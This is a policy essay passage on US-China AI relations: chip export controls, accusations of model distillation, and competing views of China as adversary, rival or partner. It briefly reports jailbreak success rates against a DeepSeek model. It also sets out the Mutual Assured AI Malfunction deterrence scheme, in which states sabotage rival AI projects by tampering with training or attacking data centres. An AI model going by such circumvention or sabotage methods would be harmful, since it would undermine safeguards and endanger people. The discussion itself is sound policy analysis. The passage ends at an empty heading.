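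They then loosened other restrictions. As part of a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made a larger change. From 15 January, officials would consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

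Under the new ceiling, a chip's "total processing performance" had to be below 21,000. This measure is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800 (990 × 16), more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls had applied since 2023. Shipments of a product to China also could not exceed half of those to American customers, exports could not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

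People who see China as an adversary regard these sales as a mistake. Harding urged Trump to send no more of America's most advanced chips and to reject any deal that weakened the controls. The January rule is also evidence that US policy does not follow the adversary view consistently. A government sure that China would use the chips against it would be unlikely to let China buy half as many as its own companies. But BIS was still comparing the two sides' strength, because it wrote the conditions to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's.

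Oddly, the policy also let a company in Beijing apply for H200s with some hope of success, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faced a presumption of refusal. On 31 May BIS issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement for overseas subsidiaries remained in force, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips from somebody else.

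BIS tried to close this route on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department saw a high risk that chips would be diverted to China. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the stated purpose was to stop companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models, and that firms with sales under way had 90 days to get the licences.

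Early signs suggest the rule will hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it broke the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). This reaction fits the security dilemma, since officials in Washington describe the controls as a precaution against Chinese military power, while officials in Beijing see an effort to hold back China's development. Each new control gives China another reason to build its own chips and find substitutes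 for American ones. Defenders of the controls answer that Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips, an aim it announced in its "Made in China 2025" plan seven years before the first of these rules. The controls probably sped up that effort, but so far they have also kept China's chips behind Nvidia's.

### The accusations of copying

One of those substitutes, distillation, has itself become a source of dispute. It involves training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The practice is common and legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, as Defense One (2026) reported. OpenAI sent Congress a similar complaint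 about DeepSeek the same month.

On 23 April, in a memo to federal agencies, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios officially accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the most advanced American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He named no companies. He promised that the government would share information about the campaigns and help American firms coordinate against them, steps that a commentary in Lawfare found underwhelming. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would go further by creating a public list of offenders and giving the government power to sanction them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

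The Chinese embassy dismissed the memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Chinese officials were more guarded in private. A US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) said that when the Commerce Department raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Later that month, after senior US officials spoke of sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

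In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies listed the models each company had allegedly targeted and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their systems, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry answered that developers everywhere, including in the US, use the technique, and accused Washington of a double standard. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the agencies had published no evidence.

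The double-standard charge is weaker than it sounds. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. An American company that trains a model on R1's answers therefore has DeepSeek's permission, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have not given permission to distil their models.

Two other doubts about the American case are more serious. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, carried by AsiaOne, found that Beijing encourages distillation in general but does not tell companies to copy American models. The accusations are therefore better evidence about the companies than about the Chinese state.

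It is also unclear how much the copying has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. The Business Times carried a Reuters report in which a person familiar with the matter said stronger American safeguards had partly caused the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model, so copying evidently mattered to that company. Yet on 23 November Z.AI released a different model, about a quarter of the size, that it said performed as well as much larger ones because of a new design.

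Chinese developers copy models through distillation partly because chip controls limit their computing power, and American officials cite the copying as a reason to restrict them further.

### What the adversary view implies for AI

If China is an adversary, an American lead in AI protects the United States, and anything that shortens the lead is a loss even if both sides profit. Chen and Li quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The policy that follows from this view is to keep chips and models out of Chinese hands for as long as possible. Harding cites analysts who think the United States has two to three years before China's AI industry has enough computing power. If they are right, withholding chips and models gives the United States time, and the value of that time depends on how American developers and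 officials use it.

On this view, safety talks look risky. Beijing might use them to win limits that courts and journalists would hold American companies to, while Chinese laboratories could ignore them in secret. Chinese experts could also learn how to make models more capable from their American counterparts. Harding advises officials to "remain skeptical" of any guardrails that they cannot enforce or verify. This advice has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and went on to run the largest secret programme of such weapons in history.

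But the Soviet Union also signed agreements that worked. In 1987 Reagan, whom Pottinger and Gallagher hold up as a model, signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) writes that the Cold War powers found shared interests in preventing accidental nuclear war and the spread of weapons "despite being adversaries". So calling China an adversary does not rule out cooperation on AI safety. Cooperation depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing, which is harder with AI than with missiles. Werbach also concedes that many dangerous uses of advanced AI, such as finding unknown flaws in software, are useful to armies and spies, and that neither government is likely to give them up.

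### Restraint by threat

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for adversaries to restrain each other without trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Its adversary faces domination if the project succeeds and a possible catastrophe if the developers lose control of the AI, so it has a strong reason to sabotage the project first. It could secretly tamper with the training, attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Since each side expects this, neither races to build superintelligence.

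Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this threat already existed. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating what they would attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. They also wanted strict control of advanced chips, partly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and efforts to make the United States more competitive.

The scheme deters a state from racing only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, mutual restraint at 40, and a race that ends in sabotage at 10. If the other side detects and stops the project with probability *q*, racing is worth 100(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 100 − 90*q*. This is less than 40 only when *q* is above two-thirds. If *q* is one-half, racing is worth 55, so the state still races.

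*q* may not be so high. Improvements in AI are harder to recognise than a nuclear launch because they come gradually, and many come from better software that satellites cannot see. A developer can also spread its work over many sites or restore a damaged model from a copy. The scheme requires a government to strike first at a nuclear-armed state on uncertain evidence about a computer program, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation criticised the scheme in 2025 as likely to cause instability.

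The security dilemma applies here too, because guards and secrecy that protect a data centre from thieves also protect it from sabotage. A rival can therefore mistake a sensible precaution for preparation for a dash to dominance. To prevent this, each government would have to tell the other what it would treat as a bid for dominance, and show enough of its own work to prove that it wasn't making one. Even deterrence would then require some of the talks that many who see China as an adversary distrust.

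## The view that they are rivals who can cooperate on shared dangers

People who take a middle position between "adversary" and "partner" see a broader reason for the United States and China to talk than deterring a rival's AI project. They expect the two countries to compete for decades and don't expect them to trust each other. But they think some dangers would hurt both countries, and that the governments can act against those dangers while still disagreeing about the rest.

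### Three versions of the position

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Campbell and Sullivan (2019) proposed that the United States coexist with China on terms that favoured the United States, and treat competition as a lasting condition to manage. Kurt Campbell later became President Biden's chief adviser on Asia and Jake Sullivan his national security adviser. They warned that Washington, having failed to change China's political system through trade and diplomacy, risked expecting competition to change it instead. They thought it unwise to contain China in the hope that its state would collapse. They also rejected a "grand bargain" that would concede Asia to Beijing as a sphere of influence, because a stronger China could break it later.

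Campbell and Sullivan advised Washington to compete first, showing that it could stand firm and impose penalties, and then offer to cooperate. They wrote that Washington had usually sought cooperation first, while Beijing had learned to make its help on global problems conditional on American concessions elsewhere. They wanted Washington to refuse such conditions.

In *The Cooperative Rivalry of US-China Relations*, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (2018) was less concerned with showing resolve, arguing that neither country threatened the other's existence as Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union had threatened its enemies. He thought the United States did not need to panic, because it had a larger economy and allies near China's coast. It would also need "power with China, not just over China" to deal with climate change and infectious disease. In *America's new Great-Power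 strategy*, Nye (2020) wrote that "cooperative rivalry" required equal attention to both words at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with putting competition first.

Ryan Hass, who directed China policy on President Obama's National Security Council, prefers the term "competitive interdependence". *Stronger* (Hass, 2021) argues that competition defines the relationship, but that both countries gain or suffer according to how well they coordinate on problems neither can solve alone. Hass told the Asia Experts Forum that some disputes, such as Taiwan, have no compromise that would satisfy both sides, and that governments can only keep them from turning into war. On other issues the two countries will be "harmed together or helped together", so strategy begins with separating the two kinds of issue.

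Because of these differences, two people who both call China a rival with whom the United States should cooperate can disagree completely about whether to sell it chips. In office, Sullivan wanted to keep "as large a lead as possible" in basic technologies, and the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips for that reason. Hass objected, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, that the controls had driven China towards self-reliance and that the two countries would be developing AI side by side whatever the United States did. The delays that Moonshot now expects suggest that Hass underestimated the controls' effect.

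### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with harms that cross borders. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, contrasts a faulty self-driving car with a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon. The car injures people where it is driven, so regulators in Shenzhen or San Francisco can deal with it, but the weapon could kill people in any country, whoever built the model.

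Neither government can prevent such harms alone, because neither controls the other's developers. The United States could make every American model safe and still suffer an attack planned with a Chinese one. But each country can reduce its exposure on its own, though not eliminate it, by patching its banks' software and tightening security at its biological laboratories. These measures would help no matter which model an attacker used.

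This view also holds that rivals can prevent a shared harm without changing the balance of power. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the classic case in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they wrote that military relations with potential enemies include "strong elements of mutual interest", above all in avoiding a war that neither side wants. They regarded arms control as part of military strategy, so a government could practise it while still competing. CNA (2023), an American naval research organisation, concluded from nuclear history that rivals should look for areas of cooperation where neither side would gain disproportionately.

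AI makes that rule hard to apply, because a method for finding a dangerous ability in a model can also help someone build it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests weighing the two effects. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have it.

Whether the United States should share such a technique depends on how it weighs a safer Chinese model against a more capable one. In a hypothetical case, the technique makes the model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. One US official rates the expected damage to Americans from the model's failure at 20 points, and the harm from each 1 percent of added capability at 1 point. By that estimate, sharing the technique prevents 5 points of harm and adds 2, so it is worthwhile. Another official, who sees China as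 an adversary, might rate the harm from added capability at 4 points for each percent, in which case sharing prevents 5 points and adds 8. The two officials can agree about the danger and the technique's effects and still disagree about whether to share it.

Finally, supporters of this view argue that rivals can do this work without trusting each other. Castro says that joint testing and research require only technical competence and coordination. That is true of some exchanges. If Chinese engineers describe a way to test a model, Americans can try it themselves and see whether it works, regardless of Beijing's intentions. But rivals can't rely on each other's promises to report accidents or limit what they build unless they can check that those promises are kept.

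### The case for AI arms control

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated nuclear limits with Moscow under President Nixon, wrote about AI at the end of his life with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union found common interests while each was trying to get ahead. They stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere to protect their own people from fallout. As the two dominant nuclear powers, both also wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had a similar but brief chance to agree on guidelines against the most dangerous uses of AI.

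They did not think the nuclear methods would transfer directly. Private companies lead AI development, software is much harder to observe and count than missiles, and the technology moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They also dismissed calls for a pause, a ban or a global controlling body, because no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a competitor might use against it. They proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately about the risks, with a joint group of scientists to advise them. Formal negotiations and an international agency would come later.

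The comparison with two nuclear powers is weaker now than it looks, because Washington and Moscow could guard their warheads, but no government can recall the copies of Chinese models that people have already downloaded. Both countries therefore have more reason to agree on tests before a model is released, and any agreement is less useful once the model is out.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) applies his 2019 argument to AI and adds two difficulties to those Kissinger and Allison named. The same model can serve a research laboratory and a weapons programme, and experts disagree widely about how far and how fast AI will advance. He concludes that fierce competition makes diplomacy more necessary. His main example is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It took more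 than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone would defend the opposite position. The statement shows that the two governments can agree on a military use of AI, though slowly.

### Sharing how to look for dangers

The most detailed recent proposal, Knight and Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), is narrower than arms control. The two countries would share their methods of searching for dangers but not their findings. American and Chinese experts might discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to expose its weaknesses, without revealing the prompts that worked. They could also compare filters that block harmful answers, but anything requiring access to a model's inner workings would be excluded.

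They argue that Chinese models endanger Americans too. They cite US government research in which standard techniques for getting around safety controls produced harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. They also report that China has begun serious testing of its own. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab assessed 18 models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

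Knight and Singer offer gene editing as a precedent. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, Chinese authorities first praised the work, then punished him after an international outcry and brought China's rules closer to Western ones. This shows that Beijing will sometimes adopt foreign safety standards. But limits on its best AI models would put China at a far greater disadvantage in its contest with the United States than the ban on edited babies, which had little effect on that contest.

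### Can a deal-making president do this?

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expected Trump's style of diplomacy to suit the middle position, even though that position might seem to belong to Biden's advisers. They argued that a president who bargains over interests and cares less about spreading liberal values removes one old source of friction with Beijing. Trump had also called AI "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control of AI. They argued that China would eventually build very capable AI, so Washington should compete while its lead lasted and use the time to agree on safeguards.

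Events have partly supported this view. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration's reasoning resembles Campbell and Sullivan's. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. The leaders met in Shenzhen despite November's chip rule. One such episode is weak evidence that competing first works, but it shows that the two governments can compete and talk in the same week.

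### What its supporters recommend and rule out

Most supporters want regular official talks limited to extreme risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. They want technical experts to take part, and unofficial meetings between scholars to continue. They also want each country to tighten safety at home whatever the other does, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". He regards binding agreements as a bonus.

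Supporters of this view disagree about how technical the talks should be. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. Knight and Singer would also include the design of tests. RAND's approach would reveal less technical knowledge, but it would also do less to improve a poorly protected model.

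Supporters of this view reject both the pursuit of victory over the Communist Party and a settlement that would end the competition. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also opposes "chips for safety", a trade in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese promises. Sheehan agrees, arguing that a government that tests its models only as a concession to foreigners will test them badly. The Trump administration followed this advice in September when it kept chip controls out of its talks with Chinese officials on the AI incident alert system, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

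### Is "something between" too vague?

A government that says it will both compete and cooperate can defend almost any decision. In *What America Wants From China*, Hass (2023) made the related complaint that officials on his own side had talked at length about competing with China without saying publicly what outcome they wanted.

Supporters can answer that the position gives officials a test for each proposal, even if it sets no final goal. Officials can ask whether the danger is shared, whether one side would gain much more than the other, and whether either side would benefit from cheating. The test favours an incident channel and weighs heavily against a joint programme to train advanced models. It gives no clear answer on chips, as the dispute between Sullivan and Hass shows. The position is therefore a better guide to safety talks than to the wider competition.

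### Does Beijing accept the division?

Americans usually decide which issues count as cooperative, and Chinese officials have reason to resent this. The US wants their help with problems that worry it while restricting the technology they want most. In 2021, Wang Yi refused to separate climate cooperation from the rest of the relationship. At the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, the US sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

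Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire concludes from the Geneva talks that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, but doubts that China will honour any serious limit while it thinks it can close the gap. McGuire therefore recommends combining a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure". McGuire estimates that Washington could extend its lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four by closing the gaps in its export controls, and argues that China would have reason to negotiate if it feared American AI.

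The history of nuclear arms control is some reason to doubt this. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to place them under international control. As Kissinger and Allison recount, the Soviet Union refused and had its own bomb three years later. The weaker side may respond to a large lead by hurrying to catch up. McGuire could reply that the American offer required Moscow to give up its programme entirely and that a smaller request might have succeeded. But the proposal also relies on AI to detect cheating, which nobody has shown it can do. McGuire says an agreement would be impossible to verify today, yet expects China to comply later for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

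Chinese concern about AI safety also appears to have grown since Geneva. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in Jewish World Review. More research does not show that government policy has changed. A better sign is that Beijing agreed to the alert system without getting chip controls onto the agenda, but it has not yet had to keep that agreement when doing so would hurt its own interests.

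### Could modest talks crowd out real limits?

Leaders may point to a dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the danger, and put off harder decisions. Kissinger and Allison thought restraints had to come before countries built AI into their security systems. If another simple joint statement takes a year, companies will release several generations of models in the meantime. Sheehan concedes that the two countries working on safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient".

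The reply is that modest contacts can make larger agreements easier to reach. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis. After a comparable scare over AI, experts who already knew each other could probably draft an agreement faster than strangers. RAND makes a similar point about Cold War work on locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, where earlier contact between specialists helped later cooperation. This reply is reassuring only if the first disaster is small enough to learn from. It would be more convincing if the talks also led each government to require tests at home that it would not otherwise have required.

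### What would count against the position

Covid-19 is one piece of evidence against this view. Hass calls the pandemic a test of many analysts' assumption that a deadly threat to everyone would bring the two governments together, and says it showed how deeply the habit of confrontation had set in. Nuclear security, another shared danger, is a second warning. The two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit that helps keep the expert talks going.

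For AI, the clearest test would be a serious incident. If either government hid it, or used the alert channel mainly to assign blame, the shared danger would have failed to produce cooperation where supporters of this view most expect it. If either government suspended the channel over Taiwan or chips, that would count against the claim that rivals can keep such cooperation separate from their other disputes. Evidence that Chinese laboratories had used what they learned in safety talks mainly to build stronger models would also count against it.

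A large enough advance in AI could also undermine this view, because Joseph Nye's version assumes that neither country threatens the other's existence. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that Chinese leaders did not yet see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. They warned that if this changed, Beijing might cut corners on safety or even go to war. If either government became convinced that the other was about to gain an AI that could disarm or overthrow it, it would see even a small transfer of capability as too dangerous and would accept few exchanges.

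## The view that they are partners, or could become partners

Xi Jinping says that cooperation should come first. In Beijing in May 2026 he told Trump that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation", according to the transcript that Senate Democrats (2026) published. Americans who call China an adversary and those who call it a rival mostly agree that competition comes first and cooperation has to fit around it. Few American officials now argue for partnership, so most of the case for it comes from Beijing, with indirect support from Western researchers who think the AI race between the two countries is partly a fiction.

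### What Beijing means by a partner

In Chinese diplomacy, a partner is much less than an ally. China has declared partnerships of various grades with about a hundred countries. Vietnam has one of the highest grades, although it fought a border war with China in 1979 and the two still claim the same islands. Beijing could therefore call the United States a partner without settling any of their disputes.

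Chinese officials set three principles for the relationship: mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. Xi said in May that achieving them was "the key to whether the relationship can advance steadily", according to China Daily's *Chinese, U.S. presidents agree on new vision for bilateral ties* (2026). Peaceful coexistence means that states with different political systems avoid war. Win-win cooperation means judging a deal by whether both sides profit, not by which profits more. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations recalls the joke that "win-win" means China wins twice, and many Americans distrust the phrase.

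Mutual respect requires the most from Washington. In Lima in November 2024, Xi gave President Biden four "red lines" that the United States should not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. The right to development bears most directly on AI, because of American export controls on chips.

Xi applied the doctrine to AI at the White House in September. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said the two countries might compete but should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Since export controls guard against China, this was also a request to relax them. Xi also wanted the two countries to work together to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Trump replied that AI concerned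 the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

### What Beijing asks in return

The main condition concerns Taiwan. At the same meeting, Xi asked the United States to "adhere to" a position of opposing Taiwanese independence, which he said would lay a foundation for "strategic cooperation". The United States has traditionally said that it does not *support* independence. Opposing it would commit the United States against something Taiwan's voters might one day choose, and the phrase "adhere to" implies that Washington already opposes it.

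Beijing also wants fewer American weapons in Taiwan. After hearing Xi's concerns, Trump said on the flight home from China in May that he had not decided whether to approve a major arms package for Taiwan, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, judged that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls and to get Washington to pressure Taiwan.

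Beijing's terms for partnership are lopsided. It asks Washington to change its policy on Taiwan and chips, and offers trade and calmer relations in exchange, while keeping the option of taking the island by force. A supporter of partnership could answer that two countries can't be partners while one arms what the other considers a breakaway province. But an American government that agreed to these terms would give up much of its leverage before it learned whether the partnership worked.

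### Does talk of a race make AI less safe?

Some Chinese scholars make a case for closer ties that doesn't depend on Taiwan. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that describing AI as a race changes how people behave. Developers who think they are racing put speed first. Officials become reluctant to share information about risks, because helping the other side looks like losing, and they start to see its precautions as hostile.

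Suppose an American lab discovers a way around a safety filter that Chinese models also use. Its managers have reason to warn the Chinese developers if they think mainly about the shared danger. But if they think they are in a race, they may fix their own model and say nothing, so a terrorist could still use the Chinese models.

Xiao also worries that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. A malfunctioning AI system may behave much like one being used to attack, and it may act too fast for officials to find out which has happened. Officials who expect hostility are more likely to assume it was an attack.

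In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China solely as a strategic rival in AI. Xiao points out that American and Chinese experts have kept meeting unofficially to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

Xiao describes a plausible mechanism but puts too much of the blame on Washington. Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged it to secure a competitive edge. Chinese state media use the same language. In July 2026 a *Global Times* commentary said the "AI race between the US and China" was moving to "more specific and hard-fought fronts", as Asia Times (2026) reported. If talk of a race makes officials secretive, Chinese leaders also contribute to the problem.

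### A fiction that could come true

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, makes the narrower claim that the existing race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mainly between American companies. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the paper addresses the belief that whoever builds it first will dominate the world. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The paper also argues that many of the people who describe a race with China stand to gain from investment or looser regulation.

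Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives some evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

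China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A state-led AGI project would probably need to pool the country's computing power, and Transformer found no concerted government effort to do so.

This is good evidence that AGI was not the central aim of Chinese policy up to early 2026. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing will do next, or about work it keeps secret. Chinese companies also have more ambitious goals than those in the official plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews another common criticism of the story, that it exaggerates China's AI capabilities.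 This criticism is much less convincing now that Chinese models compete with leading American ones on important tests.

Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the fiction of a race could become fact. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is doing so.

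There is little direct evidence that this has begun. Transformer reports one example from a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where a Chinese participant said the White House's newly published AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is a single anecdote, and China's drive for its own chips began before most of the American talk of an AGI race.

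Ó hÉigeartaigh also asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. American officials who expect AI to decide who rules the world might see a plan to automate Chinese factories as a bid for dominance. Their Chinese counterparts might see American alarm as a pretext for holding China back. Talks could correct such mistakes, so this is a useful argument for dialogue, but it gives little support to the view that the two countries are partners. A government that isn't racing to AGI can still prepare for a war over Taiwan.

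### How much the two countries depend on each other

Xi told Trump in September that Chinese and American interests were "deeply intertwined", according to *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi* (2026). Trade between the two countries supports his claim, though less than it used to. It is still large for countries that might fight each other, but goods trade fell by more than a quarter in one year, from about $580 billion in 2024 to about $415 billion in 2025, according to the US Census Bureau.

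American and Chinese researchers also still work together. *Wired* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That share, about 3 percent, was almost the same as in 2024. Scientists in each country also constantly build on methods published in the other, which this count leaves out.

American companies have begun to rely on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many models, found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of its traffic on average over the preceding year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Its users are spread around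 the world, so these figures are better evidence of the models' popularity than of American dependence on them.

Some of these ties depend more than others on the two governments getting along. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it even if relations collapse, but a factory that needs Chinese magnets every month cannot wait out a long embargo. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade encourages peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that dependence becomes a reason for conflict if they expect the other side to cut them off.

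By that standard, current expectations are low. In September the two governments extended their trade truce, due to expire in November, by only two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but had fallen behind on $17 billion of other farm goods.

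### Rare earths

China's export controls on rare earths are the clearest evidence against the partnership view. These metals go into the magnets in cars, missiles and industrial robots, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

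In October 2025 Beijing added five more metals to its export controls and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would decide case by case whether to allow exports for the most advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended these rules for a year, and Washington suspended its own rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Yet in September 2026 US officials were still saying that rare-earth deliveries had fallen short.

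China can fairly reply that it was retaliating. The United States had issued its affiliates rule ten days before China's October controls, and it has long required licences for some foreign goods made with American technology. But that reply also implies that each government uses the other's dependence against it, as one would expect of rivals.

### China's plan for governing AI

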